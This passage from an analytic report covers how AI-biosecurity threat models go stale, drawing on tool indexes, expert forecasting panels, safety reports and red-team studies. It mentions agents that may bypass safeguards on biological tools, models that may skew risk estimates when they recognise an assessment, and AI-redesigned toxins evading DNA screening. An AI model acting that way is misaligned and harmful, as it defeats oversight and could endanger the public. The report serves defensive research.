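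Lead time is more useful. According to Kemp and colleagues, the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before they captured public attention. But timing is hard to predict. The 2017 bioengineering panel put adaptable platform technologies for responding to pandemics in its most distant group, more than ten years away. By May 2020, researchers had used such platforms to develop many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates then under evaluation, so a planner who relied on the panel's estimate would have postponed work on them.

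Large panels are also slow. Kemp and colleagues intended to repeat their scan every three years. By the earlier calculation, an average of 18 months would pass between a new development and the next workshop, and in 2020 the results took almost eight more months to appear. Readers would learn of a development about 26 months after it happened, on average, even if the panel missed nothing.

### Scanning more often

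Smaller scans can appear much more often. Teran, a consultant, uses interviews with experts to write a series on AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. The winter edition came out in March 2026, and the spring edition covered events up to 1 April. The series gives a broad account of the field without the rounds of anonymous scoring used in the *eLife* scans.

Even this schedule was too slow to keep up with the releases of April 2026. The experts Teran interviewed said the preceding period had brought refinements but no fundamental shifts. Some had noticed a pause in efforts to connect large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chat assistants, to outside biological tools. Then, on 16 April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, to approved customers, with an add-on that connected the company's coding agent to more than 50 scientific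 tools and data sources. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also came out that month, and both did better than earlier models on biological tests. Teran's edition covers these releases in an addendum and calls them "step-changes" in the heading.

The addendum works like an off-cycle update, correcting the main account within the same edition, which a panel that meets every three years can't do. It also shows how quickly an expert's accurate description of the market can become misleading. A developer that had postponed testing its assistant with biological tools because of the reported pause would have had to reconsider about two weeks later.

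### An index of biological AI tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools takes a narrower approach. The research institute RAND Europe published it in September 2025 with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers wanted a method that others could repeat and a way to decide which tools to examine more closely first.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, describes how the index was made. The team defined eight categories of tool, from protein engineering and vaccine design to predicting pathogens' properties and automating experiments. It then found 1,131 tools from 76 countries by searching the scientific literature, asking experts for suggestions and running further targeted searches. It selected 57 of the most advanced to cover different tasks, types of software and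 abilities relevant to misuse.

The team assessed each of the 57 tools for its misuse-relevant capabilities and for its maturity and availability, then combined the results into one score. Availability belongs in the score because a powerful tool that only its creators can run poses a different problem from one that anyone can download. Because the score includes availability, a tool's rating can change when its owner publishes it, even if the software stays the same.

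RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results as traffic-light colours. The team rated 13 tools red, the highest level of concern, and 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source. Since the team selected the 57 tools for their advanced abilities and variety, the red share of 23 per cent can't be applied to all 1,131.

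Zakaria pointed out that nobody can recall a tool or effectively restrict it once it is openly released. A company that learns about a risky tool while it is still private may be able to persuade the owner to limit access, but after release the company has to assume that attackers can get it.

Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If development continues at a similar pace, an index not updated for another 18 months could be missing more than half of the tools that should be on it by then. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static" and is building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which is dated 1 June 2026 on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page. Eventually, RAND would use automated web searches to find new tools and a specialised language model to screen their technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools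 it flagged. RAND also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own tools before release.

Automation would shorten the wait for the next review, but the chance of catching a change also matters in the earlier formula. A language model that sorts tools by their published descriptions will find those whose developers clearly describe risky abilities, though it may miss a tool whose developers never considered its potential for misuse.

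### Few tools have safeguards

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes an automated search for biological AI models released since September 2024. The group collected about 34,000 papers and used language models to screen the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and to extract details of 1,196 models. Staff reviewed 72 notable models in full and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

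Only 3.2 per cent of the 1,196 models had any documented safeguard, such as restricted access, filtered outputs or training data without dangerous sequences. Most of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models, which Epoch AI included in its count. Excluding such language models, the share was 1.4 per cent. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for 2.5 per cent of all models. Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards worked, and warned that users can easily remove some of them.

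| | Global Risk Index | Epoch AI's database |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Since 2019 | Since September 2024 |
| Tools or models found | 1,131 | 1,196 |
| Examined individually | 57 | 72 |
| Main concern | Potential for misuse | Safeguards and openness |

A threat modeller can't use the two totals to estimate how fast the number of tools is growing, because neither inventory is a full census. Epoch AI found more models in under two years than the index team had found in about six, but it added categories, including research agents and general-purpose models, and its automated search could cover far more papers. Its own earlier dataset had also been much smaller, with more than 360 models according to *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025).

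Rules based on training computation would miss these tools. The models in Epoch AI's database used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations in training, where Epoch AI could estimate this. The top of that range is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on good data than on computing power, so lowering those thresholds would be a clumsy way to find the risky tools.

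### When an agent can operate the tools

Developers of chat assistants usually test what the assistant knows, and the index team rated what each biological tool can do. Both assessments could be accurate and still miss a threat that comes from using the two together. Suppose that in the January example a biological design tool has been freely available for two years, but using it takes programming skill and a good knowledge of biology, so a novice gets nothing useful from it. Then the assistant's developer lets it run software. The assistant still scores 38 per cent on the written questions and the design tool has not changed, but the novice may now be able to use the tool by asking the assistant in plain English.

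The developer would know that it had changed the assistant's set-up, but it might not know if somebody else published software that connected the assistant to a biological tool, or if a new tool appeared that an assistant able to run code could already use. Under the EU code, the developer might not have to update its report unless it recognised the release as an outside development that undermined its assessment.

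Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warned that combining agents with biological tools could create abilities that are not apparent when testers examine each alone. It said that agents could lower the barrier for novices by choosing a tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its outputs. They could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts combine several tools in ways that would otherwise be impractical. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also attributes the risk to combining AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each of which is useful by itself.

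The first claim now has some experimental support. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models as agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* In the first part, the agents had to name a suitable tool for a task. Many scored around 80 per cent when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All did worse when they had to work out which function a realistic research scenario required, even after the researchers allowed for questions the models refused to answer.

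In the second part, the agents had to navigate the code of two biological tools and use them for simple tasks. They completed some of the work, but most did so inconsistently, and they often failed because of mistakes in handling data or working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make biological tools easier for non-experts to use, and that researchers should now test the agents' design abilities more directly.

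These tasks were early and deliberately simple, so they don't show that an agent could guide a novice through a harmful project. The most advanced closed models, whose makers control access to them, also often refused tasks that involved viruses. A low score can therefore mean that a safeguard worked, leaving the model's underlying ability unknown. Someone who used an open model or got around the refusals might get further.

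*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents can increasingly perform computer-based biology tasks that once required experienced biologists. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, includes that benchmark in a public dashboard that tracks models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio reports that leading models have outscored human experts. The dashboard can also show when a test has become too easy to distinguish between models, which is a sign that the test needs replacing.

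The main reason for caution is that a design on a computer is still far from a working biological agent. Teran's interviewees saw the gap between AI's computational abilities and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint. Cloud labs can automate particular procedures, but they can't yet handle a human researcher's range of tasks. For now, a developer might revise its assumptions about which designs a novice could obtain but keep its assumptions about laboratory work. It would then need to watch the laboratory assumptions closely, since Teran expects AI agents and laboratories to become more integrated within 18 months.

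Testing every combination is not feasible, because the 1,131 tools in the index form 639,015 possible pairs, without counting combinations that include an agent or a third tool. It is more practical to test general skills, such as whether an agent can learn to use an unfamiliar tool from its documentation, and to try the highest-rated tools individually. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together. It also wants companies to monitor agents differently from chatbots, because the warning signs may be spread across software commands, data access and several steps of work, with nothing suspicious in any single message.

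It is unclear, however, who is responsible for the combination of agents and biological tools. The Forum maintains that the companies building these agents are not in a position to monitor the wider range of biological tools. Researchers who maintain an index can do that, but they can't see what agents are doing inside a company's systems. Unless the two groups exchange information regularly, each may reasonably conclude that its own part has not changed.

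### Tools that never reach the inventory

Inventories of biological AI tools depend on what developers publish. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited insight into models that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. It also left out 165 papers that it would have had to buy individually. Teran found that valuable data was increasingly in private hands, and that some companies gave outsiders no access to their latest models. Keeping a tool private makes it harder to misuse, but also makes it harder for people tracking the field to know what is possible. If such a tool leaked, threat modellers might not learn what it could do until others could already use it.

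Agents may also produce tools that no inventory could list, because a tool written for one user would have no paper, name or release date. The Frontier Model Forum raised the possibility that agents could reproduce parts of a restricted tool from public information, or help non-experts build new tools for narrow tasks. The Forum also cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. If so, a threat model that treats restricted access to one tool as a firm defence would need revising, even while the restriction is still in force.

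The index team recognised that rating tools one at a time has limits. Zakaria warned that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, and that the risk "fundamentally changes" when somebody connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system. An amber tool that is difficult to use might deserve a higher rating once agents can operate it well. The composite score could reflect this if assessors recorded how much skill each tool requires and reassessed that requirement whenever agents improved.

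### How much of a ranking to publish

A public list of the most dangerous tools, with reasons, would help malicious users as well as defenders. It would save malicious users the work of comparing more than a thousand tools and tell them which ones experts take most seriously. The index does not disclose which finalist tools its researchers assessed, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues. Epoch AI removed safeguard information from its public database and shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest. RAND plans to put summaries on a public website and keep the detailed assessments for trusted government users.

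Because of this caution, outside scientists can't check whether a tool deserves its red rating, and the makers of other tools can't learn from the reasoning. Companies that build AI agents are the ones who need to test their systems with the highest-rated tools, but RAND's description of the restricted service mentions only governments. A company without access would have to assemble its own list, with a fair chance of missing something RAND's experts had already found.

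The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers a possible compromise. It divides test results into three tiers: public, shared with trusted expert networks, and private. It proposes sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so would not spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to it. An index could be divided the same way, with totals and trends made public, and vetted safety teams at AI companies receiving the names of tools rated red and an alert whenever a rating changes.

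## A biorisk forecasting panel and the International AI Safety Report

A developer can learn from an index which tools exist and roughly what they can do. To decide whether a tool justifies new tests, the developer also needs an estimate of how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe. Past attacks are too rare to base this estimate on, so researchers ask experts. Expert estimates also go out of date, as one did within months in 2025.

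### Estimates tied to stated abilities

TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, between December 2024 and February 2025. The summary in the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the experts as well qualified. Twenty-seven of them had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and 78 per cent of the experts had a doctorate.

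Participants first estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. The institute also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk.

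| What experts had to suppose | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from evading safeguards, and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

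By these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The superforecasters gave similar answers on the effect of AI abilities.

Estimates of this kind are useful to the developer in the January example because they come with the conditions they depend on. If suppliers stop screening orders, the developer knows the 0.4 per cent figure no longer applies.

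### Five years early

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, researchers at SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 abilities, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

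It is usually hard to say when an expert view went out of date, because nobody wrote it down precisely enough. Here the institute could compare a dated forecast with a dated event, and the gap was more than five years. The forecast date was wrong from the start, but the baseline went out of date later. Participants had given the 0.3 per cent figure while believing that AI was years away from matching a top team of virologists, and by April this was false. If the institute had surveyed them yearly, the old figure would have stood for another ten months.

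The 1.5 per cent estimate survived the same event, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an expert gives a probability c that AI will reach the ability by early 2026, and thinks the epidemic risk will be r per cent if it doesn't. The expert's baseline should then be

1.5c + (1 − c)r = 0.3.

Since r can't be negative, c can't be more than 20 per cent. If c is 5 per cent, r is about 0.24. The baseline therefore contains a hidden forecast about AI progress, and it fails when that forecast fails. The conditional estimate contains no such forecast. Once AI reaches the ability, the expert's overall estimate rises to 1.5 per cent without anybody holding another survey. If the ability instead starts to look as likely as not, a developer can set c to 50 per cent and get 0.87. (Medians for a whole group need not fit this equation exactly, but the answers of each consistent expert should.)

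Conditional estimates also become outdated, though more slowly. Experts who imagined a model that could match virologists may have assumed it would have the safeguards of early 2025, and several developers have strengthened theirs since. The experts may also have taken the test score as a sign of broader ability, such as being able to guide a novice through real laboratory work. In that case, the estimate should be lower for a model that reached the score but wasn't much use in a laboratory.

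A later survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5 per cent figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey that the institute began planning in August 2025, at least four months after o3's result. The 77 respondents gave a median risk of 0.3 per cent for 2028, the same as the old baseline, even though they were using a broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. These respondents may have been more sceptical, or many may not have heard about the virology result. Experts may also overestimate how much news will change their estimates.

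Only a repeat survey of the original participants could distinguish between these explanations. According to TIME, the institute planned one but expected it to take months.

### How to refresh a panel

The survey by Parry and colleagues had two rounds, so it also shows how a refresh can work. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a laboratory trial to see whether AI helped novices with tasks involved in making a virus. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them and estimated the risk of an outbreak. Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, then answered again.

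The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to complete three core tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, a slightly smaller share than in the group without AI. After learning this, 26 people lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Asking the same people again makes such a small change easier to detect. Suppose a panel has n members, their answers have variance s², and each person's first and second answers have a correlation of k. The change in the panel's average then has a variance of 2s²(1 − k)/n, compared with 2s²/n for a new panel each time, because lasting differences between people cancel out when the same people answer twice. If k is 0.8, asking the same 20 people twice measures the change as precisely as asking two separate panels of 100.

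But some members drop out, as 12 of the 77 did, and the rest may become attached to their earlier answers. A sensible compromise is to keep most of the panel and add a few newcomers each round. If the newcomers' estimates differ sharply from the returning members' estimates, the panel may have stopped paying attention to something.

Anonymous rounds, like those in the bioengineering scans, let people change their minds without embarrassment, but they don't fully remove the group's influence. Parry and colleagues found that estimates of outbreak risk fell within a notably narrower range after the second round. The forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell whether the range narrowed because they learned from the trial or because they moved towards one another's numbers. An extra round would separate these two effects, with members answering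 once after seeing the results and again after seeing their colleagues' forecasts.

Showing members their past errors is difficult because the errors can be in opposite directions. Participants in the first study underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test, while forecasters in the second overestimated how useful it would be in a laboratory. A panel told only that it had underestimated AI would probably have made its laboratory forecasts worse.

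Members can also rely too heavily on a result that proves them wrong. Parry and colleagues asked what the trial would find if it were repeated in 2026 with newer AI models. The median answer was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed, and half of the answers lay between 6 and 7.5 per cent. That range is narrow for people who had just been wrong by a factor of five, and it suggests that many had replaced their own forecast with the latest result.

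Training may help. Before a panel on a different risk, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gave experts guidance on forecasting and simple exercises in judging their own confidence. Superforecasters also questioned the experts' reasons during the discussion.

### A panel that meets every few weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it set up to track opinion over three years. The panel has more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and the institute planned to survey them monthly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth wave of results, published on 2 June 2026.

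That wave was the first to repeat a question from the opening survey in the summer of 2025. The earlier waves had mostly consisted of new questions. A panel can therefore meet every few weeks and still go about a year without updating a particular estimate, the same average delay as with a yearly review. For keeping a threat model current, a short list of questions repeated every quarter would be more useful than a long list asked once.

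*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. With that much disagreement, replacing members could shift the panel's overall forecast even if nobody changed their mind. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

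The experts in the biorisk study underestimated AI on the virology test, and Parry and colleagues write that AI has been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

In a broader tournament in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In the laboratory study, the superforecasters did better than the experts, and the virologists, whose median forecast for the AI group was 40 per cent, did worst. The groups in that study were small, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

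### Shorter updates to a yearly report

A forecasting panel gives numerical answers to specific questions. Governments also want a general account of the evidence, and the best-known one for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in the UK commissioned the report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first edition came out in January 2025.

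Nine months later, the writers concluded that a yearly edition was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In January these were a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October millions of people were using them every day. The writers therefore introduced Key Updates, which PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes as shorter reports focused on critical developments.

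The first Key Update, on 15 October 2025, covered AI capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyberattacks and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues noted that the year's improvements had come largely without bigger training runs. This matters for how developers schedule their tests, because anyone who watched only the size of training runs would have missed the improvements. Bengio and colleagues also reported that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

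The second update, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences about half the time, and that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year. It left society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to the next full edition, which followed in February 2026.

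The updates shortened the wait for new information. If two gaps between publications last a and b months, a change that happens at a random time waits an average of (a² + b²)/(2(a + b)) months for the next publication. For AI capabilities, the gaps were about 8.5 and 3.7 months, so the average wait was 3.5 months, compared with about six without an update. For safeguards, the average wait was a little over four months. These figures exclude the time needed to study a change and publish the evidence, and the time then needed to write each publication.

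Governments did not have to agree on the text of the updates. An advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) commented on the second update, but Bengio and colleagues state that it "provided technical feedback only". Two lead writers and 11 others wrote the text, and Bengio had final responsibility for it. The full edition is produced in much the same way on a larger scale. More than 100 experts contributed in 2026, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

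A second international body began publishing on 1 July 2026, when a scientific panel set up by the United Nations released a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa. The report covers seven subjects, from security to agriculture and child safety, so it is less useful to a threat modeller than a short update on one topic. It gave governments another survey of the evidence five months after the February edition, but it came too early to cover the most important change of the summer, Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. Anyone relying on these publications would have needed another source to learn of that rating.

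### Too few experts, and slow to move

Few people are qualified to take part in frequent refreshes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, who thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of a field such as virology and a good understanding of AI. Some people also work on more than one publication. Bengio leads both international reports, and Malcolm Murray of the nonprofit SaferAI worked on both the second Key Update and the workshop paper. Bodies that consult the same people provide less of an independent check than their number suggests.

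The biorisk study suggests a better way to use scarce experts. The biologists were probably the right people to ask how dangerous a given ability would be, but their training had not prepared them to predict when AI would reach it. An organiser could ask people who follow AI closely about timing and combine the two sets of answers with the equation above. The timing estimates would go out of date quickly and need updating every few months. The biologists could review their estimates once a year, or when a trial gave them a reason to reconsider.

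In the laboratory study, 30 of the 65 people who answered twice didn't change their estimate of outbreak risk, even though most forecasters had badly misjudged the trial. This may have been reasonable rather than stubborn, because a trial of AI models from mid-2025 is weak evidence of what models will be able to do in 2028, and the risk also depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak.

A panel can guard against stubbornness by deciding in advance what evidence would change its estimates. Parry and colleagues asked how different results from a repeat of the trial would affect the estimates. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. When the results of a repeat trial come out, a developer can look up the matching estimate that day, and later check whether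 the forecasters changed their estimates as much as they had expected to.

Seeking consensus is a more serious cause of delay. Some workshop participants liked the idea of a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many independent models. Jackson and colleagues warn that the IPCC's need for agreement has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that it has tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and their governments would have similar motives.

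Neither effort requires everyone to agree. The forecasting institute reports medians and the spread around them. The International AI Safety Report can come out over an adviser's objection, which is probably part of the reason its second update could follow the first by only 41 days. One drawback is that the report does not bind any government. Another is that readers can mistake a median for agreement. In the first round of the laboratory study, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range around a median of 0.3 per cent.

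The workshop did not settle how often to update a risk model. Most participants favoured updating in response to events, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, over relying on fixed dates alone. Conditional forecasts already specify such events. The institute could have named the virology score in advance as a reason to reconvene the panel, which would then have met again in April 2025.

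### Language models as stand-in experts

If human experts are too scarce for monthly refreshes, language models might take their place. In a simulated panel, a researcher gives several copies of a model different expert roles, shows them the evidence, and has them estimate, compare reasons and estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a simulated panel run alongside a human one. Simulated panels cost little to repeat, so a developer could run one whenever a new test result arrived.

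Jackson and colleagues describe early results as promising because some simulated estimates correlate closely with those of human experts or with known outcomes. Agreement with experts, unlike agreement with known outcomes, matters to a threat modeller only where the experts are right. Human experts' forecasts for the virology test were off by more than five years, and a simulation that matched them perfectly would have been equally wrong.

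Tests against real events are less favourable to AI. Professional forecasters outscored the AI systems in all four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the difference could have been due to chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports these results and cautions against relying on papers in which AI equals the best humans, because many of them test it on past questions whose answers may have leaked into its training data. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a spring 2026 tournament that the professionals also won. It avoided such leaks by using questions about the future and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems.

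Even a win for AI would be inconclusive, because the questions concerned things like petrol prices a few weeks ahead, and nobody can check a forecast of a rare epidemic that quickly. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, but Good Judgment has an interest in the answer.

Asking AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. One problem is that a language model learns what experts think from what they have already published. A model trained on the 2025 study could repeat its 0.3 per cent baseline, and the developer would get last year's opinion presented as current. Jackson and colleagues cite research which found that language models give inconsistent answers from one model to the next and favour well-documented subjects, which new threats by definition are not.

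They also worry that a model capable enough to recognise an assessment might skew its estimates. This would be hard to detect because there are so few real catastrophes to compare the estimates with. A developer could reduce this danger by using models from several companies and by not letting a model estimate the risk from itself or its successor.

Adding more simulated experts helps little. If the errors of n experts have a pairwise correlation of k, their average is as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)k) independent experts. Copies of one model share their training, so k is likely to be high. If k is 0.8, a hundred copies are only as informative as about 1.25 independent experts. Human experts make correlated errors too, as the virology forecasts showed, but they have different careers and sources.

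Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust simulated estimates less than human ones, even when they are equally accurate, and suggest using both together. A developer could run the simulated panel every month and convene the human one when the simulated estimate changes sharply. An unnecessary meeting would take a few hours of experts' time. The bigger danger is that the simulated estimate stays the same when the risk has changed, because the developer would take that as a reason not to ask anyone else.

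Researchers could use the 2025 study to test how likely that is. They could take language models whose training data ended before the survey, cut off their internet access, and ask them when AI would match the virologists. If the models also answer "after 2030", a monthly simulated panel would have given no earlier warning than the experts did.

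## Feedback from red teams and laboratory trials

Expert panels estimate what attackers could do. Red-team exercises and laboratory trials have people attempt some of it under supervision, and the results can directly contradict a threat model. Two biological studies show how much the speed of this feedback can vary. In one, DNA suppliers had a first fix within about two weeks. In the other, researchers published their results six months after the last laboratory session, by which time developers had released stronger AI models.

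### A screening test that began with an open question

The developer in the January example assumes that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening software mostly compares each order with known dangerous sequences, so it relies on dangerous orders resembling something already known. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, told Microsoft Research that resemblance is no longer a guide to risk, because AI design tools can produce proteins that have never existed in nature.

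Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* traces the work to autumn 2023, when Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that screening software would miss it. Horvitz wanted a case study for a workshop and had not been told which defence to test. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of redesigned versions of one toxin, working only on a computer, and two large suppliers checked them with their screening software. Up to 100 per cent escaped detection, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

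A larger team then widened the test to about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports. The team used four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The systems flagged nearly all the original proteins, but their success with the variants differed widely, and some systems flagged hardly any of the most worrying ones. After software makers updated the systems, average detection reached 97 per cent, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

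That figure covers only the variants that computer analysis rated most likely to work like the original protein. It is also an average, so individual systems may do worse. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Diggans also said that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

| Date | Who learned of the finding |
|---|---|
| October 2023 onwards | Two suppliers, then a few trusted contacts, including White House biosecurity staff |
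| About July 2024 | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 members in ten countries |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out sensitive details |
| October 2025 | The public, through a fuller paper in *Science*; vetted researchers can apply for the rest |

Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* instead describes ten months of discreet work on a patch for suppliers worldwide. Both accounts could be true if the first fix dealt with the original toxin and the later work extended it to other proteins. Deciding what to publish took longest, between a year and a half and almost two years by Wittmann's estimate.

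This secrecy probably harmed threat modellers more than suppliers. Suppliers and software makers could fix the problem without any publication. But an AI developer that relied on DNA screening, and was not among the trusted contacts, would have kept an outdated assumption for about 14 months, until the preprint appeared. A one-sentence warning that screening might miss AI-designed variants, without the sensitive details, would have been enough to correct it.

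Before the patch was ready, even that sentence might have given an attacker an idea. The team chose to include people who were already so close to the problem that they could have repeated the experiment within a few hours anyway. Once suppliers had the patch in July 2024, the case for also warning AI developers was much stronger.

By the time the *Science* paper came out, the design tools used in the test were two years old. Diggans wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reported a harder test of four patched systems. Two handled it without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The results are reassuring about the patches, but they appeared eight months after the *Science* paper, and Horvitz had also led the original project.

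### Novices in the laboratory

The trial that surprised the forecasters in 2025 tested a different part of the threat model, the assumption that practical laboratory work stops most novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

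Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a stand-in virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The researchers also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so those filters can't explain the result.

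Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measures favoured the AI group. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

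The uncertainty is large because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, which would matter a great deal to a threat modeller. By a standard approximation, a 90 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part.

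### What an old null result still supports

One of the trial's researchers wrote in an essay for METR (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so most of their work relied on older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, and Anthropic's risk report that month was already about Claude Opus 4.6. By early December, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 were available, the trial data were more than 15 months old.

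Some findings don't depend on the age of the models. The internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate measures what novices could do in eight weeks without AI, and it will remain useful until laboratory equipment or online teaching materials change substantially. Experts disagreed widely about this baseline before the trial.

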